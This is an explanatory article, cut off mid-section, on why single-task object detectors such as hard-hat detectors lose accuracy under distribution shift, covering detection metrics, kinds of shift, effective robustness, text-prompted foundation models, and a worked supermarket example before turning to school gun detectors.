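# Why single-task object detectors fail in new settings, and whether foundation models help

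## How an object detector works and what changes when it is moved

Object detection means finding every object of certain kinds in an image and drawing a box around each one. People use object detectors to count vehicles at junctions, follow the ball in football broadcasts, and check whether people on building sites are wearing hard hats. Most current detectors are neural networks trained on images in which people have drawn the correct boxes. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its boxes come close to the human ones.

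A single-task detector draws boxes around objects from a short, fixed list of classes. Its training images usually come from one kind of place, and it often loses accuracy when the camera moves somewhere else. Researchers call the difference between the training data and the data the model is used on "distribution shift". One proposed remedy is a foundation model, which is pretrained on a very large and varied collection of data and then reused for many tasks.

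### One photograph, step by step

*Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) describes a detector that works in separate stages, which makes it convenient to learn from. It is old for the field, but *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) still lists it as a leading choice for high-accuracy work in driving, medical imaging and video surveillance.

The detector's backbone first turns the pixels of an image into features. For a photograph of a building site 1,000 pixels wide and 600 high, the output is a coarse grid of about 60 by 40 positions, each holding a list of numbers that summarise the area around it. Early layers of the backbone respond to edges and later ones to larger patterns. Ren and colleagues started with a network already trained to sort ImageNet photographs (1.2 million images in 1,000 categories) and continued its training on detection data, a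 step known as fine-tuning.

To generate box proposals, the detector next places nine reference boxes at every grid position, in three sizes and three shapes, so the photograph starts with 60 × 40 × 9, or roughly 20,000, candidates. A small network gives each candidate a score for containing an object of any kind, and four corrections that shift and resize the box to fit. Only the kinds of object on the training list count, and everything else is treated as background.

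Many of these boxes lie almost on top of one another. To thin them out, the detector measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes A and B share divided by the area they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\mathrm{area}(A \cap B)}{\mathrm{area}(A \cup B)}$$

The detector keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes those that overlap it with an IoU above 0.7, and repeats with the next remaining box. About 2,000 proposals remain, and the best 300 go on to the second stage. For each of these, the detector computes a score for each class on the list and one for background, and adjusts the box again. It then removes duplicates again, this time within each class. Finally, it discards boxes that score below the operator's confidence threshold, so at a threshold of 0.5, a box that scores 0.45 for "hard hat" is not shown.

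Two details of this design matter once the camera moves. The first is how the network learns to recognize background. During training, a candidate counts as a positive example if its IoU with a labelled object exceeds 0.7, and as a negative one if its IoU with every labelled object is below 0.3. All the negatives therefore come from the rest of the same photographs. If nobody on the building site wore a yellow cap, no training example lowered the score for that kind of lookalike, which is called a "hard negative".

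Each score can also depend on an object's surroundings. With the larger of the two backbones that Ren and colleagues tried, a proposal score is computed from an area 228 pixels across, while a distant hard hat may be 30 pixels wide. The hat's score can therefore depend on the scaffolding and the orange vest around it, and nothing in the training procedure discourages this as long as it helps.

Other designs merge the two stages, and text-prompted detectors let the user type the class list. All of these detectors output boxes, each with a class and a score.

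### Grading the boxes

*Deep Learning for Generic Object Detection* (2018) gives the usual rule for scoring a detector's predictions. A predicted box is a true positive if its class is right and its IoU with a human-drawn box reaches a set threshold, typically 0.5. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width has an IoU of exactly 0.5. Scoring goes from the most confident box to the least, and each real object can match only one box, so a second box on the same object is a false positive.

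Precision is the share of reported boxes that are true positives. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Suppose a photograph contains four hard hats, A to D, and the detector returns five boxes.

| Score | What the box covers | Best IoU with a real hat | Verdict at IoU 0.5 | Precision so far | Recall so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | hat A | 0.82 | true positive | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
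| 0.90 | hat B | 0.74 | true positive | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.75 | a yellow cap | 0 | false positive | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.60 | hat C | 0.58 | true positive | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.40 | hat A again | 0.63 | false positive | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

If the detector reports all five boxes, precision is 0.60, and recall is 0.75 because it misses hat D. A threshold of 0.8 would leave only the top two boxes, raising precision to 1.00 and lowering recall to 0.50.

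Average precision (AP) summarizes the trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) describes the version used with COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 object classes that many researchers use as their standard test. This version takes the highest precision the detector reaches at or above each of 101 recall levels from 0 to 1, then averages the 101 values. For the five boxes, the best precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then zero because the detector misses hat D at every threshold, so AP is 0.69. The mean of AP over all classes is called mAP.

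COCO's main metric averages AP over ten IoU levels, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. The same five boxes score only 0.34 on this metric, because hat C stops counting as a correct detection at 0.60, hat B at 0.75 and hat A at 0.85. A detector with "AP 0.69" in one paper and one with "AP 0.34" in another may be equally good, so it helps to check which version each paper reports before comparing scores.

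AP also fails to reflect some changes that matter in a deployed system, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If poor light at the new place lowers every score in the table by 0.3, the order stays the same and AP is still 0.69. But if the operator has left the threshold at 0.5, only two boxes now pass it instead of four, and recall falls from 0.75 to 0.50.

### Three things that can change

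To say precisely what changes in a move, let x be the patch of image inside one candidate box and y the correct answer for it, "hard hat" or "background". The training data come from a joint distribution p_S(x, y), with S for source, which records how often each pairing of patch and answer turns up. The data at the new place come from another, p_T(x, y), with T for target. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning*, classify the simple shifts by splitting the joint distribution in two ways:

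$$p(x,y) = p(x \mid y)\,p(y) = p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

Here p(y) is how common each class is, p(x | y) is what members of a class look like, and p(y | x) is which class is correct for a given patch.

A change in appearance alters p(x | y), as when a detector trained on a street camera's summer footage is run on the same cars in January, at dusk, under snow. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) uses the name "acquisition shift" for the case where the physical scene is the same and the equipment or its settings differ, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (Lemberger and Panico, 2020) describes a similar situation as an unknown distortion of the features. In covariate shift, a related problem, p(x) changes while p(y | x) does not, so the right answer for every patch stays the same. This would not harm a model that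 had learned the right answer for every possible patch, but a real model has learned it, at best, for patches like those in the source. Castro and colleagues point out that there are no guarantees for kinds of variation that the training data lacked.

A change in prevalence alters p(y) but leaves p(x | y) the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call this label shift; it is also called prior shift. For example, a detector for open umbrellas might find 90% of umbrellas and wrongly fire on 2% of everything else. If 500 of the 1,000 things in view in a wet November are umbrellas, it reports 450 real ones and 10 false ones, a precision of 0.98. If only 10 of the 1,000 are umbrellas in a dry July, it reports 9 real ones and about 20 false ones, a precision of 0.31. Recall is 0.9 in both months, and the detector is as good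 at telling umbrellas from other things as it was before, but most of its alarms in July are wrong.

The third possibility is that the labels mean something different, so p(y | x) changes. For example, annotators in one city label pickups as "car", while those in another label them as "truck". A detector trained on the first city's labels will call a pickup in the second city a "car" and be marked wrong, even if its box is perfect. Kouw and Loog call this concept shift, while Castro and colleagues call it annotation shift and attribute it to differences in labelling policy or annotator experience.

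Separating these changes matters because some are much harder to correct than others. A change in prevalence is the easiest. If the new class proportions are known, Bayes' rule corrects the scores. Suppose umbrellas and other things were equally common in training. A well-calibrated score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1, but if only one thing in a hundred is an umbrella, the same evidence gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of about 0.04. The correction here amounts to raising the detection threshold, and it does not make umbrellas easier to tell from parasols. Lipton and colleagues showed how to estimate the new proportions from the model's own outputs, without target labels. For covariate shift, one can in principle use unlabelled target images to give more weight to the source examples that resemble them, but this fails when source and target barely overlap. Kouw and Loog conclude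 that adapting to a change in label meaning is impossible without labelled target data.

In practice, these changes rarely happen separately. Moving a detector to a new camera in a new building changes the light, the mix of objects and quite possibly the labelling guidelines, so a drop in mAP alone does not show which change caused it.

### Why a good test score does not travel

Developers usually shuffle their images, train the detector on most of them and test it on the rest. A high score is therefore evidence that the detector can handle new images from the same collection, but not necessarily images from other settings.

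Kouw and Loog quote the standard guarantee. For one fixed classifier and n independent test examples from the source, the true error on that source exceeds the measured error by no more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05 this is 1.4 percentage points, which is reassuringly tight. But the target distribution appears nowhere in the formula. Collecting more source images shrinks the margin around the source error and does nothing else.

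A guarantee for the target needs extra terms. In the version that Kouw and Loog give, the question is how much worse the source-trained classifier ĥ_S does on the target than the best possible classifier for the target, h*_T:

$$e_T(\hat h_S) - e_T(h_T^*) \;\le\; e^*_{S,T} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(p_S, p_T) + C$$

The first term on the right is the lowest combined error that any single classifier can reach on the source and target data. If no single classifier does well on both, the bound is too loose to be useful. The second term measures how much the source and target data differ. For any two classifiers, we can compare how often they disagree on source data with how often they disagree on target data, and d is twice the largest such gap. C reflects how flexible the family of classifiers is. Estimating the first term requires labelled target data, and estimating the second requires at least unlabelled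 target images, so a source test set is not enough to estimate either. Because the bound is an upper limit, it does not predict that a moved detector will fail. It shows only that the source score is no longer a reason to expect success.

In an MIT lecture on out-of-distribution generalisation in autumn 2024, Sara Beery warned that random splits often produce "very falsely high expectations", because images from the same place and time resemble each other so closely. If a fixed camera takes a frame every second, shuffling puts one frame in the training set and a nearly identical one in the test set. Random splits also preserve any shortcut in the data. In Beery's example, ImageNet's pictures of fish tend to show an angler holding one up. A model that has learned "fish in a person's hands" passes the held-out test, because the held-out fish are in people's hands too.

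Accuracy can fall on new data even when nobody has tried to make that data harder. ImageNetV2 is a replica of ImageNet's test set, built from scratch. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compared 78 ordinary ImageNet classifiers on the original and the replica. Every classifier did worse on the replica, although earlier work had found that people score about the same on both. Models that did better on the original almost always did better on the replica too, so the original score was an excellent guide to which model to pick, even though it overestimated that model's accuracy on the replica.

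An operator may not notice the fall in performance. Castro and colleagues observe that data in deployment arrive without labels, so the operator cannot compute precision and recall until someone labels some of the data.

### The same job or a new one

So far, the detector has looked for hard hats both before and after the move. Asking it to find fire extinguishers would change the task. Kouw and Loog formally distinguish these cases. In domain adaptation, the sets of possible inputs and labels are fixed, and only the probabilities differ. Transfer learning is the general case, in which the set of labels may also change.

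A single-task detector may lose a little or a lot of accuracy in a new scene. It cannot do a new job, such as finding fire extinguishers, because its last layer has no output for "fire extinguisher" and its training treated fire extinguishers as background.

People often conflate two claims about foundation models: that they can detect new classes, and that they stay accurate in new scenes. A model that can box anything the user names can do something the hard-hat detector could not, but that doesn't necessarily make it more reliable when the lighting changes. It might find fire extinguishers on request and still confuse hard hats with yellow caps in a dim corridor. The two claims need different tests. Testing the first means comparing the model with a detector trained for the new job. Testing the second means keeping the classes fixed, changing the scene, and comparing each model's accuracy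 before and after. An experiment that changes the classes and the scene at once cannot separate the two effects.

It also matters how people use the foundation model, and three ways are common. In zero-shot use, they run it on a new dataset or class without training it on any examples from that dataset or class. When they use it as a backbone, it supplies the features, and they train the rest of the detector on labelled boxes. In fine-tuning, they continue training the pretrained model itself on data from their task or site.

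The last two are close to what Ren and colleagues were already doing with ImageNet in 2015, so ordinary single-task detectors also use pretraining. The difference is the scale and variety of the data, and whether that helps in a new setting is an empirical question. Ren and colleagues did find that broader detection data helped on a familiar test. Their detector scored an mAP of 73.2% on PASCAL VOC 2007, an older test with 20 everyday classes, after training on VOC images alone, and 78.8% once they added COCO. That gain doesn't show whether the detector would lose less accuracy when moved to a new setting.

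### Effective robustness

That last distinction is hard enough to draw that it needs its own measure. Taori and colleagues illustrate the problem with two models. The first scores 0.80 on the standard test and 0.75 on the shifted one, while the second scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second is the better choice today because it is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points in the move and the first loses only 5. Calling the second "more robust" because 0.76 beats 0.75 mistakes better general accuracy for robustness.

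Their solution uses the regularity from the ImageNetV2 comparison. Plot ordinary models with standard accuracy on the horizontal axis and shifted accuracy on the vertical one, and the points fall close to a line. (The axes are in logits, log(a / (1 − a)) for accuracy a, which stretch the scale near 0 and 1.) The line predicts what shifted accuracy an ordinary model should have, given its standard accuracy. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that:

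$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ its accuracy on the shifted test, and β the prediction from the line. Suppose the line predicts 0.70 for a model with a standard accuracy of 0.80, and 0.82 for one with 0.90. The first model then has an effective robustness of 0.75 − 0.70 = +0.05, and the second has 0.76 − 0.82 = −0.06. A model exactly on the line scores zero however accurate it is.

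A model with positive effective robustness can still be less accurate on shifted data than a comparable model. Taori and colleagues found that classifiers trained against adversarial perturbations (tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels) had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of video frames. Yet their accuracy on the shifted frames was, on average, 8.5 points lower than that of comparable models without this training. The training seemed to make them steadier against the small differences between neighbouring frames, but it lowered their accuracy on the standard frames so much that they were still less accurate on the shifted ones. So it makes sense to ask for the accuracy on shifted data as well.

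Across 204 classifiers, most techniques meant to improve robustness left models on or near the trend line for natural shifts. Training on much more data was the main exception, but it didn't help reliably. One network trained on 300 million images dropped 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the expected 8.6, while another trained on the same 300 million fell slightly below the line. These results predate CLIP, the image-and-text model behind much of the later claim that web-scale pretraining gives robustness.

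All of this concerns classifiers, which give one label per image. Applying the measure to detectors requires replacing accuracy with mAP and fitting a line to the scores of a fair number of ordinary detectors, each tested on both the old data and the new. Taori and colleagues caution that other shifts may follow other trends, and that the baseline may depend on a model's architecture as well as its accuracy. They also used only test sets whose labels people had carefully checked, so that a perfect model would show little drop. A camera high on a warehouse wall may produce images in which hats are too small and blurred for anyone to find them all, so part of any drop in mAP there would be due to the images rather than the detector. When a study reports results for only one detector at two sites, it gives only the raw drop, which combines the detector's weakness with the difficulty of the second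 site.

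## A hard-hat detector moved from a building site to a supermarket

Suppose a firm has trained a detector to find hard hats on building sites, and someone connects it to a supermarket's ceiling cameras. A literature search found no published test of this exact move, so the example is only an illustration. There is evidence on parts of the problem, though. The training images are public, a few researchers have tested helmet detectors on helmet photographs collected by others, and we can calculate what happens to precision when almost nobody in view wears a helmet.

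### What hard-hat detectors learn from

Many helmet detectors are trained on a few public image collections. A widely used one is the *Hard Hat Workers Dataset* (2022) from Northeastern University in China, which has 7,063 images of workers in places that require a hard hat. Its bounding boxes are labelled helmet, head (a bare head) or person. *Hardhat-Wearing Detection Based on a Lightweight Convolutional Neural Network with Multi-Scale Features*, which introduced the images, describes varied poses, some views from above, and both indoor and outdoor light, but the backgrounds are construction sites.

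*SHEL5K* (Otgonbold, Gochoo and colleagues, 2022) relabels the 5,000 images of another public dataset, Safety Helmet Detection (SHD), with six classes: helmet, bare head, head with helmet, person with helmet, person without helmet, and face. The helmet images in the Safety Helmet Wearing Dataset (SHWD) were found through Google and Baidu, and some of its bare heads come from SCUT-HEAD, a head-detection dataset.

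| Collection | Images | Helmet boxes | Bare-head boxes | Helmets as a share of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard Hat Workers, original labels | 7,063 | 19,852 | 6,781 | 75% |
| Hard Hat Workers, relabelled | 7,041 | 26,506 | 8,263 | 76% |
| SHD | 5,000 | 18,966 | 5,785 | 77% |
| SHEL5K | 5,000 | 19,252 | 6,120 | 76% |
| SHWD | 7,581 | 9,044 | 111,514 | 8% |

The SHWD counts follow the makers' description, as reproduced in Hacklines' *Safety-Helmet-Wearing-Dataset*. Otgonbold and colleagues swap the two numbers. The other collections contain about three helmets for every bare head.

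The two Hard Hat Workers rows show that relabelling added a third more helmets, which the original annotators had missed. Nelson (2020), in *Introducing an Improved Hard Hat Dataset for Computer Vision in Workplace Safety*, also pointed out the imbalance between classes and the many very small boxes. Wójcik, Żarski and colleagues (2021), in *Hard hat wearing detection based on head keypoint localization*, relabelled the images independently and counted almost 4,000 more people in the training set and over 1,300 more in the test set. About 64% of their hard-hat boxes in the training set cover less than 1,024 pixels (32 × 32).

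Missing labels do more harm than a smaller training set, because the detector learns to treat anything unlabelled as background. In SHD, annotators had boxed only 751 people. Otgonbold and colleagues used those labels to train YOLOv5x, a fast detector that predicts boxes and classes in a single stage, and its AP for "person" was 0.0003. After relabelling, its AP on the same photographs was 0.831. Part of that gain comes from fixing the test labels, since a correct box around an unlabelled person had counted as a false positive.

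Annotators also follow different rules. Wójcik and colleagues criticise the Pictor-v3 dataset for labelling a person visible only from the waist down as not wearing a hard hat, when the image doesn't show whether they are. Ultralytics, which publishes YOLO software and a protective-equipment dataset of 1,000 images, tells users not to assume equipment is missing just because a body part is hidden. For *A new method for safety helmet detection based on convolutional neural network*, the annotators drew boxes around construction workers' helmets but left pedestrians' helmets unlabelled. Under that rule a cyclist's helmet is background, so detecting one on a shopper would be a false alarm, though it would be correct under a different set of guidelines.

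*Action Recognition based Industrial Safety Violation Detection* (2024) says that public collections centre on construction and do not reflect the lighting, noise and occlusion of manufacturing plants. None of the published descriptions of the collections in the table mentions shops. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (May 2026) describes restriction to one kind of equipment or one camera viewpoint as a persistent limitation of earlier work.

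### Testing on someone else's helmets

The closest thing to a test of moving a helmet detector is to train it on one collection of images and run it on another. Wang (2025) did this with a detector for bare heads in *Automated non-PPE detection on construction sites using YOLOv10 and transformer architectures*. (PPE is personal protective equipment.) Most of the training images came from cameras on seven South Korean building sites and on workers' helmets. Wang added 530 images from SHWD and 565 from another public set, the Safety Helmet Computer Vision Project (SHCVP), then tested the detector on held-out images from its own dataset and on four public collections.

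| Test images | Source also used in training? | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP, small heads | AP, large heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang's own | yes | 92.4 | 64.8 | 96.7 |
| SHWD | yes | 87.3 | 57.4 | 94.4 |
| SHCVP | yes | 88.2 | 57.0 | 92.8 |
| SHD | no | 85.9 | 59.1 | 93.7 |
| Hard Hat Workers | no | 87.1 | 59.2 | 94.0 |

Average precision (AP) fell by 4 to 7 points. It fell by 6 to 8 points for heads smaller than 32 by 32 pixels and by 2 to 4 for large ones, so a camera that makes heads look small would probably make the drop larger. Wang attributes the drop to differences in viewpoint, light, object size and surroundings.

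Some of the drop may have little to do with the move. When Otgonbold and colleagues trained YOLOv5x on SHD's original labels and tested it on other SHD images, its AP for bare heads was 0.869. Wang's detector, whose listed sources do not include SHD, scored 0.859 on SHD images. The models and test images differ, so the one-point gap is imprecise. But such similar scores suggest that SHD is a harder or worse-labelled test than Wang's own images, and that a detector trained on SHD would have scored about the same.

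*Detection of unsafe workplace behaviors* reports a smaller drop for Sec-YOLO, a detector for missing helmets and falls. Its mAP was 92.6% on its own test images and 89.8% on SHWD images, without further training. Precision fell by about 1 point and recall by about 3. The training data had included some SHWD images. The researchers removed these from the test, but the collection still wasn't entirely new to the detector.

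Mismatched labels make such tests awkward to run. For *Fast Personal Protective Equipment Detection for Real Construction Sites*, the researchers had to relabel test images from two other collections by hand because the categories did not match their own. The collections also differed in camera distance. One showed workers far away on real sites, while most images in the other came from the internet and showed people closer up.

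A paper can report "generalization" even if its detector was retrained on the new data. *Lightweight Safety Helmet Wearing Detection Algorithm Based on GSA-YOLO* (March 2026) reports 88.1% mAP in a "generalization validation" on a second collection of 5,000 images. But the researchers split that collection into 4,000 training, 500 validation and 500 test images, which suggests that they retrained the detector on it. *SC-YOLO* (2025) reports 96.3% to 97.6% mAP in a "cross-dataset validation", which may also have involved training on each dataset.

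All these drops are measured from a home score that may itself be too high. Wang extracted 85,875 frames at regular intervals from continuous video, selected 2,297 of them, and split the final collection at random, with 60% for training. The video came from 42 fixed cameras and 35 body cameras, so each camera contributed about 30 selected frames on average, 18 of them for training. Beery warned about this kind of split, in which a typical test frame shares walls, cranes and quite possibly workers with many training frames.

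*Enhancing Construction Site Safety* (Alif, 2024) describes a more extreme case, in which a network sorts whole images into "helmet" and "no helmet". Alif turned 500 photographs into 2,886 images, nearly six versions of each, by cropping, rotating and brightening or darkening them, and only then divided the images into training, validation and test sets. If the division was random and 70% of the images went to training, the chance that none of a test image's other versions ended up in the training set is about 0.3^4.8, or 0.3%. Almost every test image would then be another version of a photograph the network had trained on.

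Essien and Frimpong (2026), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Open-Vocabulary and Fine-Tuned Object Detectors for Underground Mine Personnel Detection*, grouped their images by sequence and origin before splitting them, to reduce leakage between neighbouring frames. Ultralytics, whose protective-equipment dataset has no separate test set, advises users to run the final evaluation on independent images from the place where they intend to use the detector, which here means labelled images from the supermarket.

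### What the supermarket changes

Caps are the most obvious hard negative in a shop. In preliminary tests for *Visual Detection of Personal Protective Equipment and Safety Gear on Industry Workers* (2022), the detector sometimes mistook caps for hard hats, even though its data already included pictures of people without protective equipment doing various things indoors and outdoors. Adding pictures of caps as negatives solved the problem.

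*Optimizing Helmet Use Detection in Construction Sites via Fuzzy Logic-Based State Tracking* adds hoods and high-visibility clothing to the list of lookalikes. Another approach is to give lookalikes their own classes. Alif describes a detector by Cheng and colleagues with four headgear classes (helmet, cap, safety cap and none), which reached 71.6% precision and 80.9% recall after training on a collection of 7,656 images. That precision suggests that telling helmets from similar headgear remains difficult even for a detector designed to do so.

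Hairnets on bakery and fish-counter staff could plausibly cause errors too. A white hairnet over a rounded head has roughly the outline of a white hard hat, and a camera across the shop may capture few pixels that show the difference. Melons, yellow buckets and stacked bowls could cause similar errors. Writing about building sites, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2023) warn in *CA-CentripetalNet* that detectors which locate an object by its corners are sensitive to information at its edges, and may mistake many objects with similar edges for hard hats. In a shop, such an object may also sit in front of a fixed camera all day and cause repeated false alarms.

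The camera angle could also matter. Liu and colleagues designed their detector to favour the top and bottom edges of a box, because a worn hat usually sits on top of the head and the bottom edge can show whether there is a neck below it. From directly overhead, a worn hat appears as a round shape with shoulders around it, often with no neck visible. Systems that detect a face first and then look for a helmet above it fail outright from that angle. The Hard Hat Workers images include some views from above, so a detector trained on them would have had some exposure to the angle, though with a building site in the background.

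Indoor light is probably a smaller problem than one might expect. Wang's detector scored slightly better on bare heads indoors (93.3) than outdoors (92.4), and only about 1 point lower in dim light than in bright light. These images came from the same collection as the training data, so the comparison shows only that indoor scenes are not inherently harder. It does not measure the effect of a supermarket's lamps, reflections and crowded shelves.

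The usual response to these problems is to train on local images. EPFL's *DISAL IP43 summary* reports a significant improvement in new environments after fine-tuning on just 300 site-specific images. Even if a detector adapted well to the shop's appearance, however, helmets would still be rare there.

### Two helmets in a thousand heads

Take a detector that finds 95% of helmets and wrongly reports a helmet on 2% of bare heads. Let π be the share of heads with a helmet, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate per head without a helmet. Then

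$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

On a building site where 900 of every 1,000 heads wear a helmet, the detector reports 855 real helmets and 2 false ones. As with the umbrellas in July, only the prevalence changes in the supermarket, where perhaps 2 heads in 1,000 belong to contractors in hard hats. The detector reports about 2 real helmets and 20 false ones there.

| Place | Helmets per 1,000 heads | False-alarm rate | Real helmets reported | False reports | Precision |
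| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building site | 900 | 2% | 855 | 2 | 99.8% |
| Supermarket | 2 | 2% | 1.9 | 20 | 9% |
| Supermarket, with caps | 2 | 6% | 1.9 | 60 | 3% |
| Supermarket, to reach 90% precision | 2 | 0.02% | 1.9 | 0.2 | 90% |

Caps could easily raise the false-alarm rate. If one shopper in ten wears a cap, and the detector mistakes 42% of caps and 2% of other heads for helmets, the overall false-alarm rate is 6%. These rates are assumed for the example, but the same formula applies to any detector.

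In the last row, the false-alarm rate must be near 0.02% for nine helmet reports in ten to be right. That is almost a hundred times lower than the 2% that was adequate on the building site, and it applies to every model, whatever data it was pretrained on. Raising the confidence threshold lowers the false-alarm rate, but it also lowers recall, so the required rate falls too. At a recall of 50%, it would be about 0.01%. Requiring several frames to agree helps with brief, random false alarms, but much less with a cap, which the detector can mistake for a helmet in every frame.

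Even checking whether a detector meets the target would be hard. The test part of Hard Hat Workers contains 1,803 bare heads, so a single false helmet among them is already a rate of 0.055%. If there were none, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.17%. Showing that the rate is below 0.02% with the same confidence would take roughly 14,000 independent bare heads without a mistake, and these should come from the shop and include heads in caps and hairnets. Frames of the same shopper walking down an aisle would not count as independent.

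So far the detector has been reporting helmets, but building sites usually need alerts about people who are not wearing one, which Wójcik and colleagues emphasise is the real task. In the supermarket, a perfect detector with that rule would raise 998 alerts per 1,000 heads. The detections would be correct, but the alerts would be useless because shoppers don't have to wear helmets. Better training cannot fix this, so the operator has to switch the rule off or limit it to an area where helmets are compulsory, such as a part of the shop under renovation.

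The usual metrics would not reveal the mistake. Suppose the detector finds 95% of bare heads and wrongly labels 2% of helmeted heads as bare. For every 1,000 heads on the building site, 100 of them bare, it raises 95 correct alerts and 18 false ones, a precision of 84%. In the supermarket, its precision rises to almost 100% because there are hardly any helmeted heads to mislabel, even though nobody there needs the detector.

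Low prevalence also makes bare-head alerts less precise on sites where people follow the rules. If only 10 heads in 1,000 are bare, the same detector raises about 10 correct alerts and 20 false ones, a precision of 32%. *Large, Complex, and Realistic Safety Clothing and Helmet Detection* (2023) notes that bare heads make up only a limited proportion of the dataset it introduces. Wang, by contrast, selected frames to balance workers in full equipment against workers with something missing. That is sensible for training, but precision measured on such a selection will be higher than what an operator sees on an ordinary day.

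### Asking for a helmet in words

A text-prompted detector can look for helmets without any helmet boxes from the user. Choi and Greer (2024), in *Evaluating Cascaded Methods of Vision-Language Models for Zero-Shot Detection and Association*, tried this with OWLv2, which matches regions of an image to words. They combined SHEL5K with images from Hard Hat Workers, discarding those in which people lacked a "person" box. The combined set had 5,210 images, probably only about 210 of them from Hard Hat Workers.

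Choi and Greer compared three procedures. In the direct one, OWLv2 searched the whole image for helmets. In the nested one, it searched for people and then for a helmet inside each person's box. The cascade had three steps: find a person, crop the image to that person and find the head, then crop to the head and check for a helmet. If the last step found none, the system classified the head as bare.

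| What OWLv2 had to find | AP at IoU 0.5 |
| --- | --- |
| Helmets, directly | 0.649 |
| Helmets, within a person | 0.467 |
| Helmets, within a head within a person | 0.270 |
| Bare heads, at the end of the cascade | 0.102 |

Choi and Greer give two reasons for the decline. Each crop leaves a poorer image for the next step, and if the detector misses a person or head early on, later steps cannot find that person's helmet. But the simple search also finds helmets lying on the ground and does not show whose head is protected. The nested search links a helmet to a person, though it still counts a worker carrying a helmet in their hand as wearing it.

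The bare-head result matters most for a safety alert, but its precision never rose above 17.9% at the thresholds Choi and Greer tried, so more than four in five of these alerts were wrong even at the best setting. Every helmet that the last step misses becomes a false "bare head". A system that found every labelled head and called all of them bare would have a precision of 27%, because the test labels contain 6,158 bare heads and 16,652 heads with helmets.

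Some of the errors were in the labels. In one image, the annotators had boxed only 4 of the 9 helmeted heads, so OWLv2 lost credit for correct boxes. The labels also included helmets on the ground, which the nested search, by design, could not find. Other errors were OWLv2's own, such as mistaking construction machinery for a person and parts of the machine for a helmet in another image.

A trained detector does far better on nearly the same images. Otgonbold and colleagues trained YOLOv5x on 4,000 SHEL5K images, and it reached an AP of about 0.89 for helmets and 0.90 for bare heads on the other 1,000. It had the advantage of training and test images split at random from one collection, and the test images are not identical to Choi and Greer's, but the gap for bare heads is too wide for these differences to explain much of it.

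Choi and Greer's experiment shows that OWLv2 can take on a new task, helmet detection, with moderate accuracy and no training on these images. It does not show how well the model works in a new place, because all the images were of construction work.

Newer tests cover other models and some other workplaces. *Automated Hazard Detection in Construction Sites Using Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested two small open models, Molmo 7B and Qwen2-VL-2B, on a rule about basic protective equipment, worded ten different ways, again with construction images. *Vision Language Model for Interpretable and Fine-grained Detection of Safety Compliance* (2024) included images from a seafood factory and from hospitals, but the hospital labels are for masks, face shields and gloves, so the task changes along with the setting. For *Chemist Eye*, researchers tested whether pretrained models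 could tell, without any training on the task, if a laboratory worker was wearing a lab coat. The setting is indoors and away from construction, but a lab coat is a different object from a hard hat and has different lookalikes, and recordings staged with and without the coat do not reproduce the rarity of helmets in a shop.

The most relevant recent figures come from a September 2026 study of underground coal mines, in which Essien and Frimpong compared four text-prompted detectors, including OWLv2, with four YOLO detectors fine-tuned on mine images. The detectors had to find miners rather than helmets. At an IoU of 0.5, the text-prompted models reached an AP between 0.25 and 0.51, and the fine-tuned ones between 0.88 and 0.91. The fine-tuned detectors performed well despite dust, darkness and machinery, which had been in their training images, while the broadly pretrained models performed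 badly. Essien and Frimpong left out every image without a labelled miner, so their benchmark does not measure how often any of the eight detectors gives a false alarm in an empty tunnel. This matters for a helmet detector in a supermarket, where nearly all of the footage would have no helmets in it.

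## Gun detectors in two American schools

Guns in schools are even rarer than hard hats in supermarkets, and both missed guns and false alarms can do serious harm. Omnilert, a Virginia company, sells a gun detector called Gun Detect that runs on a school's existing security cameras. In January 2025 it gave no warning of a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee. That October it raised an alert over a bag of crisps at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland.

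People are supposed to check the software's output before anyone calls the police. Matthews (2026) describes the process in *What is Omnilalert?*, a Newsweek article produced with an AI assistant. When a possible gun scores above a set threshold, Omnilert's monitoring staff look at the image. If they approve it, the school district receives an alert with enlarged pictures and sometimes video. In Baltimore County, the district's safety office then validates or cancels the alert, and notifies the police only after validating it. Principals receive the same notifications for information only, according to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025).

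### The missed gun at Antioch

On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old student opened fire in Antioch's cafeteria. He killed a 16-year-old girl, injured two other students and then killed himself. Omnilert's software issued no alert before the shots, so the reviewers had nothing to check.

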